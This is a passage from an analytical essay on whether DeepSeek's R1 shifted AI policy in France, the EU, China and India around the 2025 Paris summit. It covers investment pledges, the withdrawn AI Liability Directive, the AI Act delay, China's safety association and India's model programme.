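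The negotiators agreed on rules for both. On 11 December 2023, Macron told an audience in Toulouse that this was "not a good idea". "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," he said, warning that the EU could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023). Thirteen months later, Sacks would make the same argument about R1, except that Macron was speaking for a continent that had no lead to lose.

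His government acted on these views. Pouget wrote that France "almost sank" the AI Act by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful models. A group of governments led by France also obtained an exemption for national security, according to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe.

Anne Bouverot, later the summit envoy, co-chaired a government commission on AI that reported in March 2024. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype and suggested that claims about these risks served to justify barriers to newcomers, which would leave AI to the companies that already dominated it. Vance made nearly the same argument in the US Senate four months later, but the French commission directed it at the Americans. Biden's order required American cloud companies to report when foreigners used their computers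 to train powerful models, and the commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and spy on them.

Bouverot chose the name "Action Summit" in the same spirit. In July 2024 she asked on the Washington AI Network Podcast what a summit about frontier models would mean for ordinary citizens, and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer and improving education. Shortly before the Paris meeting she said there was no evidence yet of AI escaping human control, and that the Bletchley summit had taken place in a rather science-fiction mood. The opening address in Paris also dismissed existential risk as science fiction, according to RUSI. These last two remarks came after R1's release, but they fit the report she had co-chaired almost a year earlier.

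The EU's change of direction started before R1 too. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the European economy. According to Csernatoni's summary, only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and 11% of EU companies used AI, compared with a target of 75% by 2030. European AI companies attracted $8 billion of venture capital in 2023, while American companies attracted $68 billion and Chinese ones $15 billion. Draghi blamed much of the EU's weakness on inconsistent and restrictive regulation.

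Csernatoni, like the legal scholar Anu Bradford, thinks other obstacles matter far more. But Brussels acted on Draghi's diagnosis. A new Commission, again under von der Leyen, took office in December 2024. GZERO Media quoted a critic who thought it was following "an entirely different strategy" from its predecessor, which had concentrated on oversight and regulation.

### Why a cheap model gave Europeans hope and fear

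Politico reports that company founders warned Macron over lunch in mid-January, weeks before the summit, that Europe was losing. R1 was not out yet, so it cannot have prompted their warning.

Stargate then made the mood much worse. A Paris-based AI expert told Politico, "You suddenly felt a gloominess descend," in a passage that Semafor's *Paris hosts AI summit as France looks to challenge US dominance* (2025) repeated. People were saying that Europe could never raise so much money. In Semafor's account, DeepSeek came next and revived the hope that European companies with few resources could still matter. R1 had come out before Stargate, but most people heard of it only afterward, which explains the reversed order. Bruno Bonnell, who ran the French state's investment programme France 2030, told Politico of two "wakeup calls".

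The hope was partly reasonable. Nobody in Europe could plan to spend $500 billion, but many companies could afford a training run like V3's or could build on R1's published weights. But a European imitator would also have needed research and staff, whose costs the $5.6 million figure excluded.

DeepSeek's releases also gave good reason for fear. Mistral had presented itself as the company that got results similar to American companies' with less computing power, and it published many of its models openly. DeepSeek now did both, and outperformed Mistral on some measures. Anyone who had chosen Mistral because it was open and efficient could switch to R1. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported in *La Machine #16*, a French technology newsletter, that Mistral called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" and released a new small model of its own. The Financial Times asked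 whether Europe's great hope for AI had missed its moment.

O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand described Europeans as swinging between believing that DeepSeek's low cost kept them in the race and expecting the United States and China to squeeze them out. Both reactions assume that Europe has to build models that rival the best. Pajot (2025) questioned that assumption in *Un « moment DeepSeek » ?*, the French original of the IFRI memo. He thought DeepSeek's success cast doubt on a business model built only on the race for computing power, and that Europe could find its own way through open innovation, because one side's gain in AI need not be another's loss.

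European leaders put large sums for computing first, as would be expected if they had mainly learned from Stargate. Their plans also gave some support to the approach R1 would have suggested, which was to favour efficient methods, open models and cheap ways of using them.

### What Macron said in Paris

On 6 February, four days before the summit, Macron told CNN that Europe needed to focus on "killing some crazy regulations". Ataman and Quest reported in *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says* that he promised reforms in February and March and wanted the EU to become "much more business friendly". His reason was the gap with the United States and China. The two journalists, rather than Macron, brought up DeepSeek, as a source of pressure on Mistral.

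His words were harsher than in 2023, but most of the ideas were the same:

| Date | On Europe's position | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "too far behind in terms of innovation" | "regulating too slowly" |
| November 2023 | | "controlled, not punitive" |
| December 2023 | "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" | AI Act "not a good idea" |
| 6 February 2025 | "We are not in the race today" | "killing some crazy regulations" |
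| 10 February 2025 | "We are back in the race now" | "we will simplify" |

Macron's statement in the CNN interview that Europe had to "synchronize with the United States" does look new. In 2023 he had complained that the EU was stricter than its competitors, but the United States under Biden was then adding rules too. By February 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, so synchronising meant deregulating. Trump was also threatening the EU with tariffs. The change of US president explains this part of Macron's position better than R1 does. At the summit, he spoke more tactfully of synchronising "with the rest of the world".

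Macron discussed DeepSeek on France 2 television on 9 February. According to CGTN's *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025), he said France had no plans to ban it at the moment. In the same interview he announced €109 billion of investment in AI, which he explained as France's equivalent of Stargate.

Macron made his full case the next evening, speaking to investors and executives at the Grand Palais. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), does not mention DeepSeek and presents China mainly as a country to work with. His argument was about electricity, people and speed. Americans might say "drill, baby, drill", he said, but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. That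 is an average of about 10 gigawatts, enough for ten of the largest data centres then planned in France.

He then promised to approve data centres and new AI products the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge. Most of the deregulation he described concerned building permits, grid connections and clinical trials, which slow down many industries and have little to do with the safety of AI models. He also called the summit a "wake-up call for our European strategy". Trump had called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" two weeks earlier.

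Macron also urged European companies to buy European AI, and noted that the owner of Peugeot and Citroën had just reached an agreement with Mistral. The French newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, criticised the summit as a vast operation to promote France. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights organisation EDRI told Hersey that Macron had delivered "a Trumpian show of force" for investment and deregulation.

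### Where the €109 billion came from

The €109 billion was a sum of separate pledges from private and foreign investors, and the state contributed little. Fortune (2025) reported the largest of them on 7 February, the day after the French presidency announced it. Monaco Life's *Macron’s AI push* lists several others:

| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | Data centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt |
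| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI infrastructure over five years |
| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure |
| Digital Realty | €6 billion | Data centres in Paris and Marseille |
| Apollo | €5 billion | Energy projects for AI |

These five total between €67 billion and €87 billion, depending on how much the Emirates spend. Amazon's share included €1.2 billion that it had already announced.

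R1 is unlikely to have started many of the negotiations behind the investment pledges, though it may have hurried a signature or helped an official argue for a larger number. It is hard to tell from the announcements when the talks began. Investors published most of the pledges within a few days of the summit, an obvious occasion to announce them. But they would normally need months to study sites, power supplies and financing for projects of this size, and R1 had been out for only 17 days when the Emirates' deal became public. Macron also said that the government had already identified 35 sites with local authorities, and at the summit he described the investments as "confirmed", which suggests that at least some were well advanced.

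Stargate is more likely than DeepSeek to have influenced how France presented the total. Macron told his audience that it was "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, after adjusting for the size of the two countries. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so Stargate's $500 billion corresponds to about $100 billion in France, and €109 billion was then worth about $112 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, the French figure was about twice as large as Stargate. If the French government had already collected a set of existing deals, the Stargate announcement on 21 January would have given it a strong reason to add them up and publish the total.

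Capacity Media reported in *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was backing both Stargate and the French campus. MGX probably saw France more as a second place to build than as a rival to Stargate.

France also had a domestic reason for turning to private money. In March 2024, Bouverot's commission asked for an additional €10 billion. Macron's party then did badly in the European elections and lost a snap parliamentary election. The country struggled to form a stable government while politicians called for deep budget cuts. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported that by January 2025 the official plan had shrunk to a public interest foundation with €2.5 billion over five years. With so little public money available, Macron needed foreign money to announce anything large.

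The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that France had attracted investors through its own advantages, including available land and good data connections. That explanation makes the government look good, but it accounts for the pledges better than R1 does. Investors alarmed by a cheap Chinese model in January would have been unlikely to respond by promising tens of billions for data centres in February.

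### What von der Leyen promised

Von der Leyen spoke on 11 February, just after Vance had attacked European regulation, and rejected the idea that Europe had fallen behind. "Too often, I hear that Europe is late to the race," she said, according to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She argued that the race was "far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". Macron had told CNN five days earlier that Europe was not in the race at all. Both nevertheless concluded that Europe had to invest and simplify.

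R1 would have been the obvious example for her to show that the order was not fixed, because an unknown company had come close to the leaders within two years. She also praised open source as part of a "European brand" of AI, and said she wanted developers to compete on ideas and not only on "their access to chips or the size of their financial firepower". Listeners could easily have thought of DeepSeek, but she did not name it. She may have thought it unwise to hold up a Chinese company as a model for Europe in front of the American vice-president, or her staff may have been working from older plans. Openness had been a French priority for years, which is enough to explain her praise of open source without R1.

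The plans themselves mostly point the other way. She announced InvestAI, a programme that would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that investors and companies had pledged, for a total of €200 billion. It included "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres "to train very large models". They would follow twelve smaller "AI factories", public supercomputers that start-ups and scientists could use. She said the EU had set these up in "just a few months", so the work must have started well before R1. If the Commission had taken the cheap model as its guide, it would have had less reason to make training very large models the next step.

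Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people, in place of 27 national ones, and said that safety was in the interest of business. Bouverot had used a similar argument on the podcast in July 2024, when Meta and Apple were holding back products from the EU. Von der Leyen then said, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." Hersey noted that she gave no details.

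The day before, the Commission's head of digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, had also promised to simplify the rules and apply them in a business-friendly way. China Daily's *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI* (2025) attributed the growing pressure on the EU to Trump's repeal of Biden's rules. Hersey also wrote that the EU began retreating "under huge pressure" during the summit. OpenAI added to that pressure by saying Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it overhauled its regulation. OpenAI could have made the same demand without R1, which did not make Europe's rules stricter or its market less attractive.

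### Why the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive

On the evening of 11 February, hours after von der Leyen's speech, the Commission published a work programme that included plans to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* gives the time of publication. To many people, the planned withdrawal looked like an immediate concession to Vance.

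The September 2022 proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In most European countries, a person claiming compensation must prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This is difficult when the damage comes from a complex system whose workings only the company knows. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains the two remedies in the proposal. A court could order the company to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved the other elements, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the damage, and the company would have to show that it had not.

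The directive itself had weaknesses. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption applied only if proof was excessively difficult, a threshold the text did not define. Its preamble suggested that it would not cover cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision. The EU had also just revised its product liability law to include software, so some legislators considered a second law unnecessary. The revised law still does not cover some harms, such as purely financial losses.

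The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission adopted the programme on 11 February and presented it to the European Parliament the next day. The Commission was withdrawing 37 proposals in all, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025). One was a regulation on patents for technical standards, which had nothing to do with DeepSeek or the summit but was dropped for the same reason. Vance's speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, because officials would have needed much longer than an afternoon to draw up such a list.

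Earlier American pressure might have influenced the Commission's decision to withdraw the AI liability directive. Verfassungsblog considered this possible, but thought the directive's prospects had been poor before the summit. Table.Media, however, called the withdrawal a surprise, and Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* recounts that the Commission had been committed enough to send out an updated version in July 2024. The Commission's attitude clearly changed during the next seven months, when Draghi published his report, a new Commission took office, Trump won the election and technology companies lobbied for simpler rules. R1 came out only 22 days before the programme. The Commission did not cite it, and cheap Chinese models have little bearing on whether EU governments can agree on the burden of proof in a lawsuit.

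Some members of the European Parliament and some governments tried to save the proposal but failed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed its withdrawal at the end of July 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

### The delay to the AI Act

The AI Act was much harder to undo because it was already law. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules due in August 2026 for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications. It wanted to tie their start to the completion of the technical standards that companies need to comply, with a latest date of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also proposed that companies no longer be required to train their staff in AI, and that governments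 and the Commission encourage such training instead.

The official reasons were missing standards and the cost of compliance, as part of a broader programme to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive. A company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement before the standard for it is finished, and the standards were late for reasons unrelated to China. The concern about compliance costs goes back to Draghi, and DeepSeek was at most one more example of the competition he had described.

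American pressure is a more serious rival explanation, because it continued throughout the year and targeted the EU's digital laws. Csernatoni wrote in May 2025 that enforcement of the Digital Services Act was "in limbo", and asked whether the EU was adjusting to reality or giving in to Washington. In her account, the EU presented the change as unavoidable because of geopolitical risks, especially its dependence on foreign chips and cloud services. But she also pointed out that companies and governments had won exceptions through lobbying while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The pressure to weaken it therefore predated both Trump's second term and R1, even if Trump's return made it harder to resist.

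Science|Business reported that Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, were among those who wanted simpler rules that November. At a conference in Paris on the 25th, Macron said "We have to stop being naïve" and asked governments and companies to support European AI systems. By then he was as concerned about relying on American technology as on Chinese, which suggests that fear of DeepSeek was not his main motive.

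### Macron's different tone in New Delhi

Macron's message was different at the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. He called for international cooperation, transparent algorithms and the protection of children, and warned against the concentration of technological power. He also criticised dependence on either the United States or China. Bombourg (2026), in the business newsletter *Week 8*, described the change as a move from selling in Paris to governing in New Delhi.

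Macron's message did change between Paris and New Delhi, but he had already raised some of the same concerns in Paris. In the French part of his speech at the Grand Palais, he promised to defend copyright and to keep protecting children and teenagers. He also told the investors that he would discuss "smart regulation" with the other leaders the next day. His audience in New Delhi was different. He was speaking to governments, many of which had no large AI companies and worried about depending on foreign ones. Events since Paris had also given him new material, and Bombourg noticed an unmistakable jab at Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

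Macron seems to have believed all along that the EU's rules should not burden its own start-ups and that governments should restrain the largest foreign platforms. If R1 had persuaded him in January 2025 that Europe could no longer compete if it regulated, his speech in New Delhi would be hard to explain, because the competition had not become any easier by then. American officials saw only his support for restraining foreign platforms. That winter Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, called the AI Act "an absolute disaster", even though the Commission had already proposed to delay much of it.

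Macron also kept seeking investment. He approached Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, directly, and Son told La Tribune that he was "very impressed" by the president's personal commitment, Fortune (2026) reported in May. SoftBank, one of the companies behind Stargate, planned 5 gigawatts of data centres in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts in the north by 2031. Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion, according to Euronext. SoftBank's first stage comes to about €15 billion per gigawatt, compared with €30–50 billion for the Emirates' campus, probably because some investors include costs, such as chips, that others leave out.

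## What did China, India and other governments take from it?

China kept the position on AI governance it had held since 2023, though DeepSeek gave it a much better example of what it recommended. India came closer to changing course. Ten days after R1's release, India's government invited companies to build Indian models and agreed to let DeepSeek's models run on Indian servers, but it had planned most of this programme the year before. The release clearly caused Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea to restrict the use of DeepSeek's chatbot. These restrictions added rules rather than removing them.

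### China's position before and during the summit

Fifteen months before R1 was released, President Xi Jinping presented China's general position on AI in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The initiative asks countries to share their knowledge and make AI technologies available "under open-source terms". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, clearly a complaint about American export controls. It also calls for tests based on a system's level of risk, human control of AI, and a larger role for developing countries and the UN.

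China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. But at the Seoul summit, its representatives attended without signing the governments' statement on a network of safety institutes, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The Paris declaration suited China better. It favoured open models, referred repeatedly to the UN and required very little on safety, so China had enough reason to sign it even without DeepSeek's R1.

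Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who represented Xi in Paris, told the summit on 10 February that China was willing to "share achievements" in AI with other countries. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he presented the 2023 initiative as China's contribution to AI governance and invited developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's account does not mention DeepSeek. China had been making similar offers for over a year, but this one was more credible because people around the world were now downloading a strong Chinese model for free.

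### The new safety network and the exchange with Bengio

China also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it described as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad. Some members test models for dangerous abilities, but the association itself did not seem designed to do so. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it as a loose network without a secretariat and suggested that the government had not yet decided how to approach AI safety.

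R1 did not lead to the association. Singer and colleagues traced it to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s and gained influence after Bletchley. Two prominent scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had publicly called for a Chinese institute in July 2024. Still, China was adding a safety body, though a weak one, just as American officials were playing safety down.

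Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and one of the best-known people behind the association, appeared on a panel with Yoshua Bengio the day before the summit opened. She thanked him for his "very, very long" International AI Safety Report and joked that she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. Hersey took this as disparagement. But *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua's CISS, shows that she also said the report had received much attention in China and quoted one of its conclusions with approval, so the joke is poor evidence that China dismissed the risks.

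Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open source. Fu argued that when everyone can see how a model works, people have "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the large companies' secrecy made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. R1 made Fu's argument harder to dismiss, though the argument did not depend on it, because Bengio had to compare specific Chinese and American models.

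Fu also regretted that relations between the two countries were worsening just as the science was advancing quickly. She called such political interference a third source of danger, after how people use AI and the technology itself.

### Did DeepSeek give Beijing a stronger hand?

A stronger bargaining position would let China get concessions from other governments that it could not get before. There is little sign that this happened in Paris. The declaration's passages on openness reflected French plans from November, and the United States did not relax its export controls. Some Americans even cited R1 as a reason to tighten them.

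The effect inside China was easier to see. Within weeks, Premier Li Qiang and then Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Singer and colleagues wrote that the government had since given more priority to using AI throughout the economy and making China self-sufficient in it. They thought the government supported the safety association largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and that this could conflict with its more urgent aim of economic growth.

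By July 2026 China had more bargaining power. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, where China also established a World AI Cooperation Organization. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the popularity of Chinese open models gave Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology. Many companies' models had built that popularity over 18 months, and R1 was only the first to become famous.

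China could also become less open. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, either for safety or to stop know-how leaking abroad. Beijing could do that for future models, but it can't withdraw R1's weights because they are already public.

Another contributor to the DigiChina discussion, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, thought that Chinese leaders had begun to take the safety of China's AI models more seriously because the models were approaching the frontier. When the models were further behind, officials considered their safety a distant problem and mainly regulated applications. If Lu is right, a smaller gap made Beijing more cautious, at least in what it said, which is the opposite of what the race argument implies. But Lu added that China still placed only modest requirements on the developers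 of such models, and that it was unclear whether action would follow.

### What DeepSeek had promised about safety

In December 2024, a month before R1's release, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a think tank under the industry ministry had announced. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared them with the Seoul summit commitments, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed.

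The two texts are similar and in places identical. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to find severe dangers, to be open about what those models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. The Chinese text has more detail on protecting data and infrastructure. It also includes a line on precautions for open-source projects, which is relevant to DeepSeek.

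The most important difference is that the Chinese commitments put much less emphasis on thresholds for unacceptable risk. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to define such thresholds and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. Singer suggested that Beijing might have found these limits too restrictive while it was trying to reassure technology companies after its crackdown on the industry a few years earlier.

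Neither set of promises was legally binding, but Singer took the Chinese one seriously because the industry alliance that led the work had also helped write voluntary pledges in 2019 and 2020. Those pledges became a basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He hoped more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones.

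Only part of that happened. MiniMax and 01.ai were signing up just before the summit, but DeepSeek was not, and it is unclear whether anyone from the company came to Paris or signed anything there. In July 2025 Chinese companies renewed the December commitments in a slightly expanded form. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent", so its success evidently had not made it more willing to promise precautions. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, although Western companies' record was patchy too.

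### What India announced ten days after R1

On 30 January, three days after technology shares fell, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. He also said that DeepSeek's models could run on Indian servers after security checks. *India's AI Awakening* (The Diplomat, 2025) describes this as a "dramatic shift" caused by DeepSeek, which it says settled a long debate about whether India should build such models at all.

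Most of the measures had a longer history:

| | Before R1 | Announced on 30 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian models | Part of the IndiaAI Mission since March 2024 | Call for proposals, with the first models expected within 10 months |
| Chips | Target of at least 10,000; tender opened in August 2024 | 18,693 from ten suppliers |
| Safety | Eight research projects selected | An IndiaAI Safety Institute |
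| DeepSeek | Bans on more than 300 Chinese apps and services since 2020 | Hosting on Indian servers after security checks |

The Indian Prime Minister's Office's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* includes a plan for "indigenous" models that handle text and images, as well as models for particular sectors. A month before R1, the IT ministry told parliament that it had held several rounds of consultations on how to build them (MeitY, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). Vaishnaw said that officials had been working on the framework for 18 months (Aryan, *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*, 2025). But the January call covered a wider range of models, including general language models, so R1 may have made the government more ambitious.

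Two figures that The Diplomat cites are weaker evidence of a change than they appear. The number of chips rose from 10,000 to more than 18,000, but suppliers had to submit their bids by 28 November 2024, so they were not responding to R1. The mission's annual budget rose from about $66 million to $240 million just after the market fall, but the cabinet had already approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, an average of about $240 million a year.

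India's government used DeepSeek to justify a decision it had already made. When critics said that India was spending too little on AI models, Vaishnaw replied that DeepSeek had needed only $5.5 million to build a very powerful one, according to Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek*. Sacks had used R1 in the same way three days earlier. The ministry's press release on the call for models, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), does not mention DeepSeek.

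The government's other release that day, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), said that India's computing facility had about nine times as many chips as DeepSeek. The comparison counts only the cluster that trained V3, not DeepSeek's other chips, and India would have to share its chips among many start-ups and researchers.

Only the decision on hosting clearly depended on R1. India had banned TikTok, WeChat and hundreds of other Chinese services on security grounds, so it was unusual for a minister to welcome a Chinese product. Open weights made that possible, because an Indian company can run the model without sending users' data to China. Two Indian cloud providers, AceCloud and Krutrim, were offering DeepSeek's models by the next day, according to Rediff's *Ola's Krutrim, AceCloud Host DeepSeek AI Platform in India* (2025).

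R1 therefore shifted India's position less than the timing suggests. It changed how the government treated one Chinese technology and probably hurried the call for models, but the government had decided to build them almost a year earlier.

### What Modi said about open source

Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, told the other leaders on 11 February that "we must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency". He also said that models should be efficient in size, data and resources, pointing out that the human brain writes poetry and designs spaceships using less power than most light bulbs. He announced that India was building its own large language model to suit its diversity. The full address, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, does not name DeepSeek.

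Listeners could easily have taken Modi's passage on efficiency as a reference to R1, but he connected openness to India's earlier work. India had built low-cost public digital systems for 1.4 billion people on an open network, and he called this the foundation of its AI mission. Hersey noted that India and China were now both promoting open source. As the world's largest democracy, India did not fit well into the contest between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI that OpenAI described in Paris.

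### Which governments restricted the app?

Governments that worried about DeepSeek mostly worried about its app, which sends what users type to servers in China. Four of them acted within about four weeks of R1's release:

| Government | Date in 2025 | Restriction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about which data it collected and where it kept them |
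| Taiwan | 31 January | Digital ministry told public agencies not to use DeepSeek | Risk of information leaking to China |
| Australia | 4 February | Government bodies had to remove DeepSeek from their devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | Early February | Several ministries blocked it on work computers | Concern about sensitive data |
| South Korea | 15 February | Privacy regulator suspended new downloads | Doubts about compliance with privacy law |

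The restrictions on DeepSeek's app were clearly a response to people using it, because no government had a reason to restrict it before then. R1 therefore did not simply push governments towards lighter rules.

But the restrictions followed established policies. Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also over privacy, and Australia had banned TikTok from government devices the same year. Taiwan had long kept Chinese technology out of its public agencies. None of the four governments changed its view of AI in general or acted over the kinds of danger discussed at the Bletchley summit.

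An Italian company could still run R1 on its own computers, as Krutrim did in India. India and the four governments were all responding to the problem that the app sent data to China. India's solution was to run the same model on different servers.

### Could any country now build its own AI?

R1 was encouraging for countries that had assumed they could not afford to compete. After the summit, Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the claim that "DeepSeek has shown that all countries can be part of AI." New America argued more cautiously that DeepSeek's approach could spread advanced AI far beyond the largest companies if others could replicate it.

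The idea of a national or "sovereign" AI predated DeepSeek's releases. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, toured the world telling governments that it was "not that costly", while selling them the chips for it. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said India "should not even try" to build foundation models, but in Delhi on 5 February 2025 he said it should be a leader of the AI revolution. Magzter's *India's DeepSeek for Its Own AI* attributed the change to R1. Altman also had a commercial reason to encourage India, since it had become OpenAI's second-largest market.

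The project looked affordable on India's figures. The government promised computing time for less than 100 rupees, or about $1.20, per chip-hour after subsidies. At that price, the 2.8 million chip-hours that V3 needed would cost about $3.3 million, an amount dozens of countries could pay.

Indian developers would still have to pay for everything left out of DeepSeek's widely quoted cost figure. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI training consultancy, warned in BBC's *India seeks AI breakthrough* that "there was much more capital behind it", and that India lacked investors willing to wait years for a return. India was also short of good training data in its own languages. Nevertheless, the government had received 506 proposals by spring 2025, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, and it selected four start-ups first. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau counted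 12 Indian models in development.

Adapting R1 is much cheaper than training a new model, but the adapted model can keep the original's political bias. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, tested two Indian chatbots based on DeepSeek's models and compared them with the originals. One was myShakti, which the company Yotta had advertised as India's first "sovereign" chatbot, apparently without retraining the model. It praised China's human rights record in Xinjiang and sometimes described a disputed part of the Himalayan border as Chinese.

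Krutrim had changed its version more thoroughly. It described the border as disputed and answered questions about China in detail, but refused to answer questions about Modi, including who he was. China Media Project concluded that open models could help other governments, as well as China's, control public debate. Removing Beijing's censorship from a chatbot therefore may not give a country's citizens a freer one.

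Taiwan is developing its own model, partly to depend less on Chinese ones. It is trained on Taiwanese government data, the island's minority languages and traditional characters, which mainland China no longer uses.

American models carry a different risk for other countries, because the US government can restrict access to them. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to block foreigners from its advanced models, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian university IIT Madras. Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure. The order gave them a reason to want Indian models even if building them cost far more than DeepSeek's figures had suggested.
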